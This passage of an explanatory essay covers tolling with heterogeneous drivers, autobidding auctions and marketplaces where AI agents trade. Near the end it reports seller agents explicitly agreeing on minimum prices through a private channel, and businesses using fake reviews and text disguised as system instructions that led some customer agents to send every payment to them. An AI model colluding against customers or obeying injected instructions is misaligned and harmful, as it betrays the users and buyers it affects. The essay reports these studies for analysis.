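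Their theorem covers drivers with the same origin and destination on a series-parallel network, which is one built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. On such a network, differences in how drivers value time and money never raise the total cost, whatever the delays, the tolls and the mix of drivers.

The proof starts by finding a route that the uniform population uses and on which every road is at least as busy with that population as with the varied one. Such a route always exists because it can be built by choosing among smaller and smaller parts of the network. When two parts lie side by side, the route takes one that carries at least as much traffic with the uniform population as with the varied one, and at least one of them must. When they lie end to end, all the traffic passes through both, so the route does too. This step is repeated within each chosen part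 until only single roads remain.

Every driver in the varied population could take this route, so no driver's cost is higher than it would be on this route. The route's cost rises linearly with *r*, so its average over all the drivers equals its cost to a driver with the average *r*. The route is at least as busy in the uniform population, so its cost there is at least as high, and every uniform driver incurs that cost.

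One of Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova's examples has two roads. The first takes 1 minute and has a toll in dollars equal to the share of drivers using it, so the toll is $0.50 when half the drivers use it. The second takes 2 minutes and is free. The table compares three populations on these roads, each with an average *r* of 1.25.

| Minutes given up to save $1 | Share on the first road | Average cost in minutes |
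|---|---|---|
| 1.25 for everyone | 80% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 for half, 2 for half | 50% | 1.63 |
| 0.5 for half, 1.5 for a quarter, 2.5 for a quarter | 67% | 1.67 |

Two types do better than one because the drivers who mind the toll least use the toll road. Adding the third type reduces this gain slightly. Some of the drivers with an *r* of 1.5 join the toll road until it is no better for them than the 2-minute free road. They gain nothing, but they push up the toll for the drivers already there. The theorem guarantees that a mixture does at least as well as a uniform population, but not that each additional type helps.

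The result also depends on weighting tolls by how much each driver minds them. If Pigou's narrow road has a $0.50 toll and everyone has an *r* of 1, the drivers spend 750 minutes travelling. If three-quarters of them instead ignore the toll because their employers pay it, and the rest have an *r* of 4, the average is still 1, but 750 drivers use the narrow road and travel time rises to 812.5 minutes. The total cost still falls, from 1,000 minutes to 812.5, because the drivers on the toll road don't mind the toll. An authority that cares about travel time, or an employer that pays the tolls, would consider this worse.

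### A link that makes everyone later

Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova show that for any network that is not series-parallel, some combination of delays and tolls makes variety among drivers harmful. The simplest such network, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, has two routes, each with one congested road and one long road. The congested road comes first on one route and last on the other. A congested road takes 2*x* minutes when a share *x* of the drivers use it, and a long road always takes 2.5 minutes. A link between the midpoints of the routes lets drivers use both congested roads and avoid both long ones. The link takes 1 minute and has a $1 toll.

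If everyone has an *r* of 1, half the drivers take each route and lose 3.5 minutes. Nobody uses the link, because that route would be equivalent to 4 minutes with the toll counted. If instead half the drivers ignore tolls and the other half have an *r* of 2, those who ignore tolls take the link. Each congested road then carries three-quarters of the traffic and takes 1.5 minutes, and every driver loses 4 minutes. Raising the toll would not help, since the drivers using the link ignore it, but closing the link would bring everyone back to 3.5 minutes.

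Ordinary street grids are full of such cross-links, so the guarantee won't cover most cities as a whole. But the harm has a limit. Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, proved that on a series-parallel network, drivers of one type never do worse in a mixed population than if all the drivers were of their type. On the Braess network, they do no worse than they would among twice as many drivers, all of their type. The drivers with an *r* of 2 lose 4 minutes in the mixture, compared with 3.5 if all the drivers were of their type and 4.5 if there were also twice as many. The multiple is higher on more complicated networks. It depends on the network's shape and not on how the other drivers behave, so the limit holds even if the others are trying to cause delays.

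### Different origins and destinations

When drivers start in different places, differences in how one group's members value time and money can hurt another group. In another example from Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova, two equally large groups set out from different towns. The first group can take a 1-minute road with a $2 toll or a free road shared with the second group. The second group can use only the shared road, which takes 3 minutes without the first group and 9 minutes if a quarter of the first group joins.

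If everyone has an *r* of 1, the first group takes the toll road, and every driver in both groups has a cost of 3 minutes. Now suppose three-quarters of the first group ignore tolls and the rest have an *r* of 4. The toll road would cost the drivers who mind tolls 9 minutes, so they move to the shared road. The second group's average cost rises from 3 minutes to 9, but the first group's stays at 3, so a study of the first group alone would find no harm.

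To rule this out, Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova need a stricter condition. The roads open to each group must form a series-parallel network, which is divided into blocks at the points that all the group's drivers must pass. Any two groups must share a block completely or not at all. The number of drivers entering each block then stays the same whatever their preferences, so the original theorem applies to each block separately. The example breaks this condition because the second group shares only one of the two roads in the first group's block.

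The groups must also have the same average *r*. Otherwise, variety can triple the total cost even on two parallel roads. Drivers who try to reduce everyone's delay can also do harm. According to *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024), a mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers does no harm on parallel roads that are open to all. But if the two groups have different routes available, altruism can do unlimited harm on series-parallel networks.

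### Drivers who learn, and traffic that changes

All these results assume that drivers know the delays. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) study drivers who learn about a road only by using it. In their example, road B always has a delay of 1/2. Road A has a delay of 1 with probability equal to its share of the traffic, and no delay otherwise. Patient drivers try both roads and end up evenly split, with an average delay of 1/2. A fixed toll of 1/4 on road A reduces its share to a quarter and the average delay to 7/16, the lowest possible.

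New drivers in the example expect road A to be slow three times out of four. If they care less than a third as much about their next trip as about the current one, they never try it, so they never learn that the empty road would have no delay. With the toll, drivers who care less than half as much about their next trip never try it either, so a toll that helps patient drivers can discourage exploration. To set the toll, the authority has to know how quickly delays rise with traffic and what the best split is. Fudenberg and He show that with patient drivers, the loss from errors in the tolls is at most twice the largest error on any route.

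Those drivers all weigh time against money in the same way. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) considers two equal groups, one valuing time three times as much as the other, who gradually move towards whichever of two identical roads is better for them. An even split minimises total travel time, but the value of the time lost is lowest when one road is quieter, with 5/12 of the drivers, all from the group that values time more. Total travel time is then about 3 percent higher than with an even split, but the value of the time lost is about 4 percent lower.

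An authority that could see every driver's group might set each toll to the current cost of the delay one more driver would cause. From some starting points, this leaves both groups evenly split between the roads, because the tolls are then equal and nobody has a reason to move. Fujishima's alternative sets tolls as if each road already had the best mix of drivers. It requires only the total traffic on each road, the size of each group, and how each group values time. Fujishima proved that with two groups and two roads, this leads to the best result from any starting point where both groups use both roads.

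Drivers may also differ in how much they value the trip itself. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) includes an example in which drivers can stay at home. If their values for the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cost of delay equals the share who travel, half the drivers travel when there is no toll. A toll of 1/3 reduces the share who travel to a third and raises total welfare from 1/8 to 1/6, counting the toll as money that someone else receives.

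Rush hours are harder to model because a queue at one junction affects another junction later. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) studied tolls that change from moment to moment. When all drivers have the same destination and travel within a limited period, tolls can produce any feasible traffic pattern in which nobody drives back out of the destination, even if drivers value time differently. With several destinations, tolls can produce only some patterns. Under certain technical conditions, these are the patterns in which drivers could not lower their combined cost by trading places within the existing traffic.

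### Fleets instead of single drivers

The theorem on variety also assumes that each driver is too small to affect the delays. A company that routes a large fleet does affect them, and it has a reason to avoid delaying its own vehicles. If one company controlled all 1,000 cars in Pigou's example, it would send 500 down each road even without a toll. Two companies with 500 cars each would put 667 cars on the narrow road, and the total travel time would be 778 minutes. With ten companies of 100 cars each, the total travel time would be 917 minutes. The companies all have the same kind of objective, so this loss grows with the number of agents, not the number of types.

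A toll designed for single drivers can also be too high for fleets. With two companies that value a minute at $1, a toll of $0.50 would leave only 333 cars on the narrow road, and the total travel time would still be 778 minutes. The right toll would be $0.25. To set the right toll, an authority has to know who makes the decisions and how much they value time, and it must be able to charge them.

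## Bidding agents with different aims in advertising auctions

Advertisers rarely choose each bid for advertising space themselves. They give an automated agent a goal, such as winning as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 each, and the agent does the bidding. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* that such agents handle more than 80 percent of online advertising traffic. The agents differ in how much weight they give to cost, and this affects which advertiser gets which space.

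A value maximiser tries to win as much value as possible while keeping its total spending within a set proportion of that value. A utility maximiser, like a traditional bidder, tries to maximise value minus payment, so it never pays $6 for an advertising slot worth $2 to it. A value maximiser may do so if it has saved enough on other slots, because its limit applies to total spending rather than to each purchase.

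Researchers usually judge the outcome by its liquid welfare, the most that advertisers could pay for what they receive while staying within their limits. If an advertiser will spend at most $1 for every $4 of sales, ads that bring in $100 of sales count as $25, or as $15 if its budget is only $15. Liquid welfare does not subtract payments, because the platform receives them. Like the VCG rule, it gives more weight to advertisers with more money and ignores the people who see the ads. The values below already include the spending limit, so a value maximiser can pay up to the full value of what it wins.

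### How savings on one slot pay for another

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Google's Ad Exchange switched to this format in September 2019. Suppose two agents bid for two slots at the same time:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, a value maximiser | $10 | $2 |
| B, a utility maximiser | $0 | $6 |

The best outcome gives slot 1 to A and slot 2 to B, for a total value of $16. But nobody competes with A for slot 1, so A wins it for almost nothing. A can then bid just over $6 for slot 2, because it would spend about $6 in all and win $12 of value. B has no reason to pay more than $6, so A gets both slots in every equilibrium, and the total value is $12. If A were a utility maximiser, it would bid at most $2 for slot 2, and B would win it.

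A's advertiser may not be happy either. If it really cares about profit, it would have done better with slot 1 alone, which would have made it $10 instead of the $6 it made with both.

A needs to be fairly sophisticated to do this, because it has to bid far above its value on one slot and far below it on the other. A simpler agent multiplies all its values by the same number. In a first-price auction, it pays that multiple of its value for everything it wins, so the multiple can't exceed 1, and A would bid at most $2 for slot 2. In *Autobidder's Dilemma* (2024), Deng, Mao and colleagues note that first-price auctions reach the best possible welfare when value maximisers all bid this way, but may lose half of it when they can vary the multiple. Each agent can gain by varying its multiple, even though total welfare may fall.

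Bidding a single multiple of value protects welfare less when winners pay less than they bid, because the multiple can then exceed 1. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) studies searches in which one advertiser can win several slots for different products. Its value maximisers bid this way, but the worst equilibrium still achieves only half the best possible welfare, both under the VCG rule and when each winner pays the next-highest bid.

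### Why the guarantee is one-half for value maximisers

Deng and colleagues proved how bad the worst equilibrium of a first-price auction can be. Their model allows any number of bidders and slots, with a separate auction for each slot. A bidder's values for different slots add up, and no bidder has a budget. Bidders may choose their bids at random, and each knows the probabilities of the others' bids but not the bids themselves. Value maximisers have to respect their limits only on average.

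| Guaranteed share of the best welfare | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisers only | 86.5% | 100% |
| Value maximisers only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 45.7% | 50% |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The second-price figures assume that no agent uses a bidding strategy when another would always do at least as well and sometimes better. Without that assumption, the worst equilibrium can lose everything. The 86.5 percent figure is Jin and Lu's result for bidders who are unsure of each other's values. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) gives an earlier proof that such bidders keep at least 63 percent.

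If the example is changed so that A values slot 2 at one cent and B values it at $9.99, A can still outbid B, and the total drops to just over half of what is possible, $10.01 out of $19.99. The result would be the same if B were a value maximiser, because B has no savings to spend and so can't pay more than $9.99.

To see why value maximisers never lose more than half of the best possible welfare, suppose one of them bid its full value for every slot. It would pay exactly what the slots it won were worth, which is within its limit. In equilibrium it must therefore win at least as much value as it would with those bids. If those bids would still lose a slot that it values more than anyone else does, some rival must be paying at least that much for the slot. The highest value of every slot is therefore covered either by value that the agents win or by money that they pay, so value and payments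 add up to at least the best possible welfare. Since payments can't exceed value, value must be at least half of that welfare.

### Why adding utility maximisers lowers it

This argument doesn't work for a utility maximiser. Bidding its full value would leave it no profit, so it bids less and accepts that it will sometimes lose. A rival can then keep it out of a slot for much less than the slot is worth.

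Suppose C, a utility maximiser, values slot 1 at $10. D, a value maximiser, values slot 2 at $5.49 and has no use for slot 1. Ties go to the bidder that values the slot more. D gets slot 2 for nothing and uses the savings to bid at random for slot 1. It chooses its bids so that C's chance of winning rises just fast enough to offset the higher price:

| C's bid for slot 1 | Chance of winning | C's profit if it wins | C's average profit |
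|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 15.9% | $10 | $1.59 |
| $5 | 31.7% | $5 | $1.59 |
| $8.41 | 100% | $1.59 | $1.59 |

C has no reason to bid more than zero. If it bids zero, it wins $1.59 of value on average, and D pays an average of $5.49 for slot 1, which is exactly its limit. D needs only $5.49 of value elsewhere to keep C out of a $10 slot 84 percent of the time. The total value is $7.08 out of a possible $15.49, or 45.7 percent.

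Deng and colleagues proved that no first-price auction in their model does worse than this. They first worked out the least that rivals must pay to keep a utility maximiser out. If it wins a slot worth *v* with probability *x*, the other bidders pay at least

(1 − *x* + *x* ln *x*) *v*

for that slot on average. At *x* = 1/2 this is only 15 percent of *v*. When a value maximiser wins half the value of the slots that it values most, by contrast, total payments for those slots must be at least 50 percent of their value.

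They then combined this formula with the earlier argument for slots that value maximisers value most. Value maximisers can't pay more in total than the value they win, so they can only afford to shut out so many utility maximisers. The worst case occurs when they win all of their own slots and spend the whole value of those slots on keeping utility maximisers out of theirs. The guaranteed share is then the smallest value of

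(1 + *x* ln *x*) / (2 − *x* + *x* ln *x*),

which is about 0.457, at *x* ≈ 0.159. These are the odds in the example with C and D.

In a second-price auction, a utility maximiser does best by bidding its full value, so it is no easier to outbid than a value maximiser. This is why mixing the two types doesn't lower the guarantee in this auction.

The example with C and D is fragile because it relies on D making expensive bids for a slot it has no use for. These bids don't make D worse off by its own measure. If the slot were worth even a little to D, it could win every time by bidding a cent against C's bid of zero, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The example with A and B is more robust, because A gains from taking slot 2.

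### More than two types, and budgets

Agents can also fall between the two extremes. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets*, a paper first posted in 2025, let each agent maximise

value − *t* × payment,

where *t* is 0 for a value maximiser, 1 for a utility maximiser and anything in between for other types. All the agents must still keep their payments within the value they win. The slots' values no longer have to add up, so the results also cover advertisers for whom each extra ad is worth less than the last.

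The results cover coarse correlated equilibria as well as ordinary ones. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents' bids may be correlated, but no agent would gain by switching to a plan fixed in advance. Agents can reach these equilibria by learning, if in the long run they do about as well as the best fixed bid would have done. Allowing for more outcomes can lower the guarantee, which is why the figure for utility maximisers below is 63 percent rather than 86.5 percent.

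| Values of *t* among the agents, without budgets | Guaranteed share of the best liquid welfare |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 63% |
| All 0.5 | 59% |
| All 0 | 50% |
| 0 and any others up to 0.797 | 50% |
| 0 and any others up to 0.9 | 48% |
| 0 and any others up to 1 | 46% |
| Any mixture between 0.741 and 1 | 55% |

Once value maximisers are present, the guarantee depends only on the highest *t*. A population with a hundred types spread between 0 and 1 has the same guarantee as one with only the types 0 and 1. A new type lowers the guarantee only if its *t* is higher than all the others and above 0.797. The number of agents doesn't affect the guarantee either, since two bidders and two slots are enough to produce the worst case.

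Budgets lower the guarantee to what it would be if value maximisers were present, even when there are none. The guarantee for utility maximisers is 63 percent without budgets and 46 percent with them. Liquid welfare counts an agent that wins more value than its budget only for its budget, so by this measure the agent already has as much as it can get. The same is true of a value maximiser whose value is capped at that amount, so the proof can replace one with the other. Budgets can therefore give agents with one objective the same guarantee as a mixed population. For ordinary equilibria among budgeted agents that include no value maximisers, the exact figure is still unknown when the highest *t* is above 0.797, but it lies between the bound for that *t* and 50 percent.

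These results take the agents' instructions as given, but advertisers can choose them strategically. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) studied this choice as a game in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*. If advertisers can set budgets and don't randomise their choices, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible liquid welfare. If they can state only a value per click or a target return, the best possible liquid welfare can exceed the equilibrium's by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers. The number of agents can therefore matter, depending on which instructions the platform accepts.

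### How reserve prices help

A platform can limit the loss by setting a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept for a slot. Suppose it can predict values well enough to set each reserve at 90 percent of the slot's highest value. In the example with A and B, the reserves are $9 for slot 1 and $5.40 for slot 2. A now saves at most $1 on slot 1, down from almost $10. Each time A takes slot 2, it pays at least $5.40 for something worth $2 to it, which uses up at least $3.40 of its savings. It can afford this at most 29 percent of the time, so the average total value is at least $14.80, compared with $12 without reserves.

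Most of that value goes to the platform, which collects at least $14.40 instead of about $6. Reserves can therefore increase total welfare while leaving advertisers with less.

Balseiro, Deng and colleagues showed in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) that a platform can use reserves in this way without knowing each agent's type. Under the VCG rule, a utility maximiser doesn't change its bid in response to a reserve, but a value maximiser has to, because the higher price uses up its savings. For mixtures of the two types, the table applies Balseiro and colleagues' formula for VCG and the formulas of Deng and Colini-Baldeschi and their colleagues for first-price auctions.

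| Reserve as a share of the highest value | VCG, no budgets | First-price, no budgets | First-price, with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 50% | 67% | 65% | 61% |
| 90% | 91% | 91% | 88% |

The first column gives the lowest share for any slot, so a single badly underpriced slot can weaken the guarantee. A reserve that is too high is worse, because the slot goes unsold. If the platform knows how far its predictions might overshoot, it can scale them down. But Balseiro and colleagues leave open how the platform should make the predictions. If it learns them from past bids, advertisers may have a reason to bid low now to get lower reserves later.

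The budget column also assumes that every slot is sold. When extra ads bring diminishing returns, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found equilibria with reserve prices in which slots go unsold, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large.

### What happens in ordinary markets

A lower guarantee for mixed populations doesn't mean a particular market would do better with only one type. In the example with A and B, the total would still be $12 if B were a value maximiser too, because A could still outbid it.

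Competition should also keep many markets away from the worst case, which depends on an agent winning something valuable for almost nothing. If a third agent valued slot 1 at $9, A would have to pay about $9 for it and have little left for slot 2. The third agent's bid would work much like a reserve price. The bounds hold for any number of bidders, so they can't show this benefit.

Some evidence from data exists, but little of it covers auctions that mix bidders with different aims. Balseiro and colleagues tested reserve prices in VCG auctions on partly artificial data based on real advertising auctions, and the results supported their theory. Relevant Audience's *AI ad-buying agents entered 86% fewer auctions and paid 13.4% less* (2026) reports a comparison by the company DataBeat, which covers more than 200 bidders and 35 billion ad impressions a month. The AI agents chose which auctions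 to enter, while conventional systems bid on a much wider range. But the figures in the headline don't show what either group was trying to maximise or how much the ads were worth to the advertisers. The AI agents may just have bought cheaper ad space.

To measure the loss in a real market, a platform would need good estimates of what each slot is worth to each advertiser. Bids alone could mislead the platform, since A bid more than $6 for a slot it valued at $2.

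## Marketplaces in which AI agents trade

One proposal is to let AI agents buy and sell whatever they need from each other, including computing time, data and finished work. This is broader than an advertising platform, which auctions one kind of good and sets all the rules. Prices would determine which objectives are met when they conflict, and the agents wouldn't need a common owner or a coordinator.

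### From Contract Net to virtual economies

Computer scientists had the idea of programs trading with each other long before language models. In Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol (1980), a program announces a task to other programs. Those able to do it send bids, and the first program awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner can then put parts of the task out to bid. Smith's programs all worked on one problem, so a bid described what a program could do and didn't need to include a price. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed computational markets, in which programs with different owners charge each other for processor time, memory and services. Michael Wellman's market-oriented programming (1993) uses a market to do a calculation. The programmer describes a problem, such as routing freight through a network, as a small economy, and the computer adjusts prices until supply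 equals demand for every good.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, apply the idea to AI agents that work for different people and companies. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. Such an economy can be designed or grow by accident, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene.

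How closely an agent economy is connected to the ordinary economy matters because agents trade faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed, probably because of how automated trading programs reacted to each other. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to ordinary businesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a partial barrier, in which agents use a separate currency and exchanging it for ordinary money is controlled. A complete barrier would make the agent economy useless, since agents have to book real hotels and buy real goods.

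In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One can let the other have it in return for agent currency, then spend that currency on a request that matters more to its user. The two agents on the power grid could not do this, because they could only trade one device setting for another.

Tomašev and colleagues would also give every user the same amount of agent currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The agents then bid for shared resources, and the result is fair if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency. Suppose Ann and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ann's agent buys tonight's slot on a shared computer for 80, and Ben's buys tomorrow's for 10. This is fair if Ann doesn't prefer tomorrow's slot with 90 credits left over, and Ben doesn't prefer tonight's with 20.

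Giving every agent the same budget, regardless of its user's wealth, is one way to decide how much each agent's objective should count. But a more capable agent may spend the same budget better, and people without agents can't bid at all. Anyone who registers under several names also gets several budgets. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan.

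In a proposed "mission economy", public bodies would pay agents for progress on a shared problem such as climate change. The payments would give agents with different private objectives a reason to work towards the same goal, but agents might find ways to get paid without making progress towards it.

### What a price saves

An agent in a market needs to know only its own objective and the price, whereas a coordinator needs to know every agent's objective. If an hour of computing costs $4, an agent buys it when the hour is worth more than $4 to its user, regardless of why other agents want computing time. A new type of agent may change the price, but nobody has to test it against each existing type, whereas the operator of a mobile network would have to. Tomašev and colleagues expect payment to encourage agents to specialise, so a successful market may increase the number of types.

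Imas and Krishnan tested how much prices help as the number of objectives grows. They gave each language-model agent a different good and the goal of obtaining another agent's good, so every added agent brought a new objective. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of attempts succeeded. Letting the agents issue IOUs helped little, and the IOUs never came to be used as money. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money, every agent obtained its target good, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

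Barter fails because two agents rarely want each other's goods. Suppose each agent has one good, which exactly one other agent wants, and the wants are otherwise random. Among eight agents, about one on average belongs to a pair that want each other's goods. The average is still about one in a group of a hundred, so nearly everyone needs a long chain of swaps. With money, each transfer in the chain becomes a separate sale.

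A central planner also helped only slightly in the experiment, which is surprising because a short conventional program that knew what each agent had and wanted could have arranged all the deliveries at once. The planner's failure therefore reflects how these agents used it more than any weakness of central planning. The experiment was also an easy test of the exchange, because the exchange ran without faults and every agent could be satisfied. It had to overcome miscoordination but not a conflict of objectives.

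### What prices leave out

Two agents will make a deal if both gain, even if someone else loses more. For example, a shop will book a night-time delivery that saves it $5 and disturbs neighbours who would pay $8 for quiet, because the neighbours have no part in the sale.

Shared goods have the opposite problem, since agents buy too little of them. An office air filter might cost $90 and be worth $40 to each of three tenants. The tenants should buy it together, but none of their agents would buy it alone, and each would prefer the other two to pay.

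Like the VCG rule, prices give more weight to agents with wealthy owners, so a retailer can outbid a charity for an hour on a scarce machine.

Finally, a seller without competitors may hold back goods to keep the price high. Suppose a dataset costs $2 a copy to supply, and one buyer would pay $10 and another $5. The seller earns $8 by charging $10 and selling one copy, but only $6 by charging $5 and selling two. So it charges $10, and the second buyer goes without a copy they value at $3 more than it costs to supply. Having several sellers would usually prevent this, provided they compete on price.

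### Whether agents know what they can do

An agent that sells its work has to estimate its costs and its chance of success to set a sensible price. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, explain what a market could gain from good estimates. Suppose a task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 and can do half of such tasks, while a better agent costs $4 and can do 80 percent, independently of the first. The buyer's average net value is $4 whether it always uses the cheap agent, always uses the better one, or runs both at once. If each agent knows in advance whether it can do a given task, the buyer can pick the cheapest capable one and average $6.90.

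A coordinator could also get most of this gain without bids. It would get $6 by trying the cheap agent first, checking its work, and using the better agent only if the cheap one failed. The market's advantage is larger when checking is difficult or a failed attempt is expensive.

To see whether agents have this self-knowledge, Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to forecast their chances on 93 real software repairs. They then turned the forecasts into bids. An agent received payment only if it succeeded and lost $2 if it failed, so its break-even bid was

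(token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is its forecast chance of success. Each model bid alone against a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won if its bid was lower.

| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
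| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 succeeded equally often, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions because it forecast a higher chance of success. Based on its average forecast, Gemini would bid about $0.15 before token costs, while GPT-5.2 would bid about $1.16, above the highest possible price. If GPT-5.2 had forecast its success rate accurately, it would have bid about $0.48 and won roughly half the time.

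The models also underestimated their costs. Gemini forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Showing each model a summary of its past results brought the average forecast of success close to the actual rate, but average profit didn't improve. A model needs to predict which tasks it will fail, and a summary of its past results doesn't identify them.

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 tasks and then do the work. The models completed 29 tasks in one run and 23 in a second. When a central router, also a language model, assigned the tasks instead, they completed 27. GPT-5.2 working alone completed 24. The two market runs differed from each other by more than either differed from the router run, so the results can't show which method is better. With better tools, GPT-5.2 alone completed 37, so the choice of tools made more difference than the choice of agent.

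These models are now old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. The bidders also differed only in design, so the test measures how well a market finds the right worker, but not how well it settles a conflict between objectives.

### Customers and restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a market in which AI agents both bought and sold. In the larger version, 100 agents represented customers and 300 represented businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. At first, the customer's agent didn't know which restaurants had parking, for example, and the restaurants' agents didn't know the customer's budget.

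A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every item and amenity on their list. Bansal and colleagues valued a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $12 on average, a customer who pays $11 for the right one gains $13, and one who pays $10 for the wrong one loses $10.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, though most of the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

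When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The market stayed the same size, so these losses came from giving agents more options to consider, not from adding more agents.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This rewards businesses for replying faster instead of offering better food or lower prices, though it does no harm if all the offers are equally good.

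Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by the customers' agents, not to misaligned incentives. Their measure leaves out the businesses' income. When a customer pays $2 too much for the right meal, the measured gain falls by $2, but total welfare stays the same because the restaurant receives that $2. Total welfare falls when the customer gets the wrong meal or none.

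### When one side has a better agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

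The employees didn't know that Anthropic was running four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

In the versions that mixed the models, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

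The buyer kept the $27 that the bicycle's owner lost with Haiku as the agent. A weaker agent reduces total welfare only when it misses worthwhile deals. Haiku made fewer deals, which suggests that it missed some worthwhile ones.

People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred Opus's purchases and sales. If they had all chosen at random, at least 17 would have picked Opus about 17 percent of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its results, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

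Tomašev and colleagues worry that such gaps will grow when agents negotiate far more often than people do. Losing $2.50 on one sale is trivial, but an agent might make thousands of deals a year. Competition among agent providers would help only if users could tell which agents were costing them money.

### Sellers that stop competing

Agents of similar ability can also harm a market if they cooperate. In August 2026, Anthropic tested groups of three to eight seller agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. They all bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10.

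In the standard theory of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down to cost. Suppose three sellers each have a cost of 10 per customer, charge 14, and share 90 customers equally, so that each earns 120. A seller that cuts its price to 13 wins all 90 customers and earns 270. The others then cut their prices too, and the profit soon disappears. All three would earn more if they agreed to keep the price at 14.

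When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they read each other's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

The private agreement is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also arrive at the same price if they competed hard. Anthropic doesn't report how far the prices stayed above 10, which matters more than whether they matched.

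Anthropic links the collusion to how similarly its agents act. Sellers built on different models, or with different costs, might find it harder to collude, so more varied agents could help customers. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and lost most of the benefit of cooperating.

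### Which rules make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rules for games like this. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. The other games involved paying into a common fund, trusting a partner to share a profit, and undercutting a rival's price.

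Each kind of rule gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate:

- With repetition, the same players meet again after each round with a probability of 80 percent. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, a defector expects 3 points now and 4 later, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout.
- With reputation, players change partners each round but can see what their new partner did in the last three rounds.
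- With a mediator, players can let a third party choose for them. It cooperates if everyone has delegated and defects otherwise, so delegating is never worse than defecting.
- With a contract, players agree on payments in advance. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2 points, it keeps only 1, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

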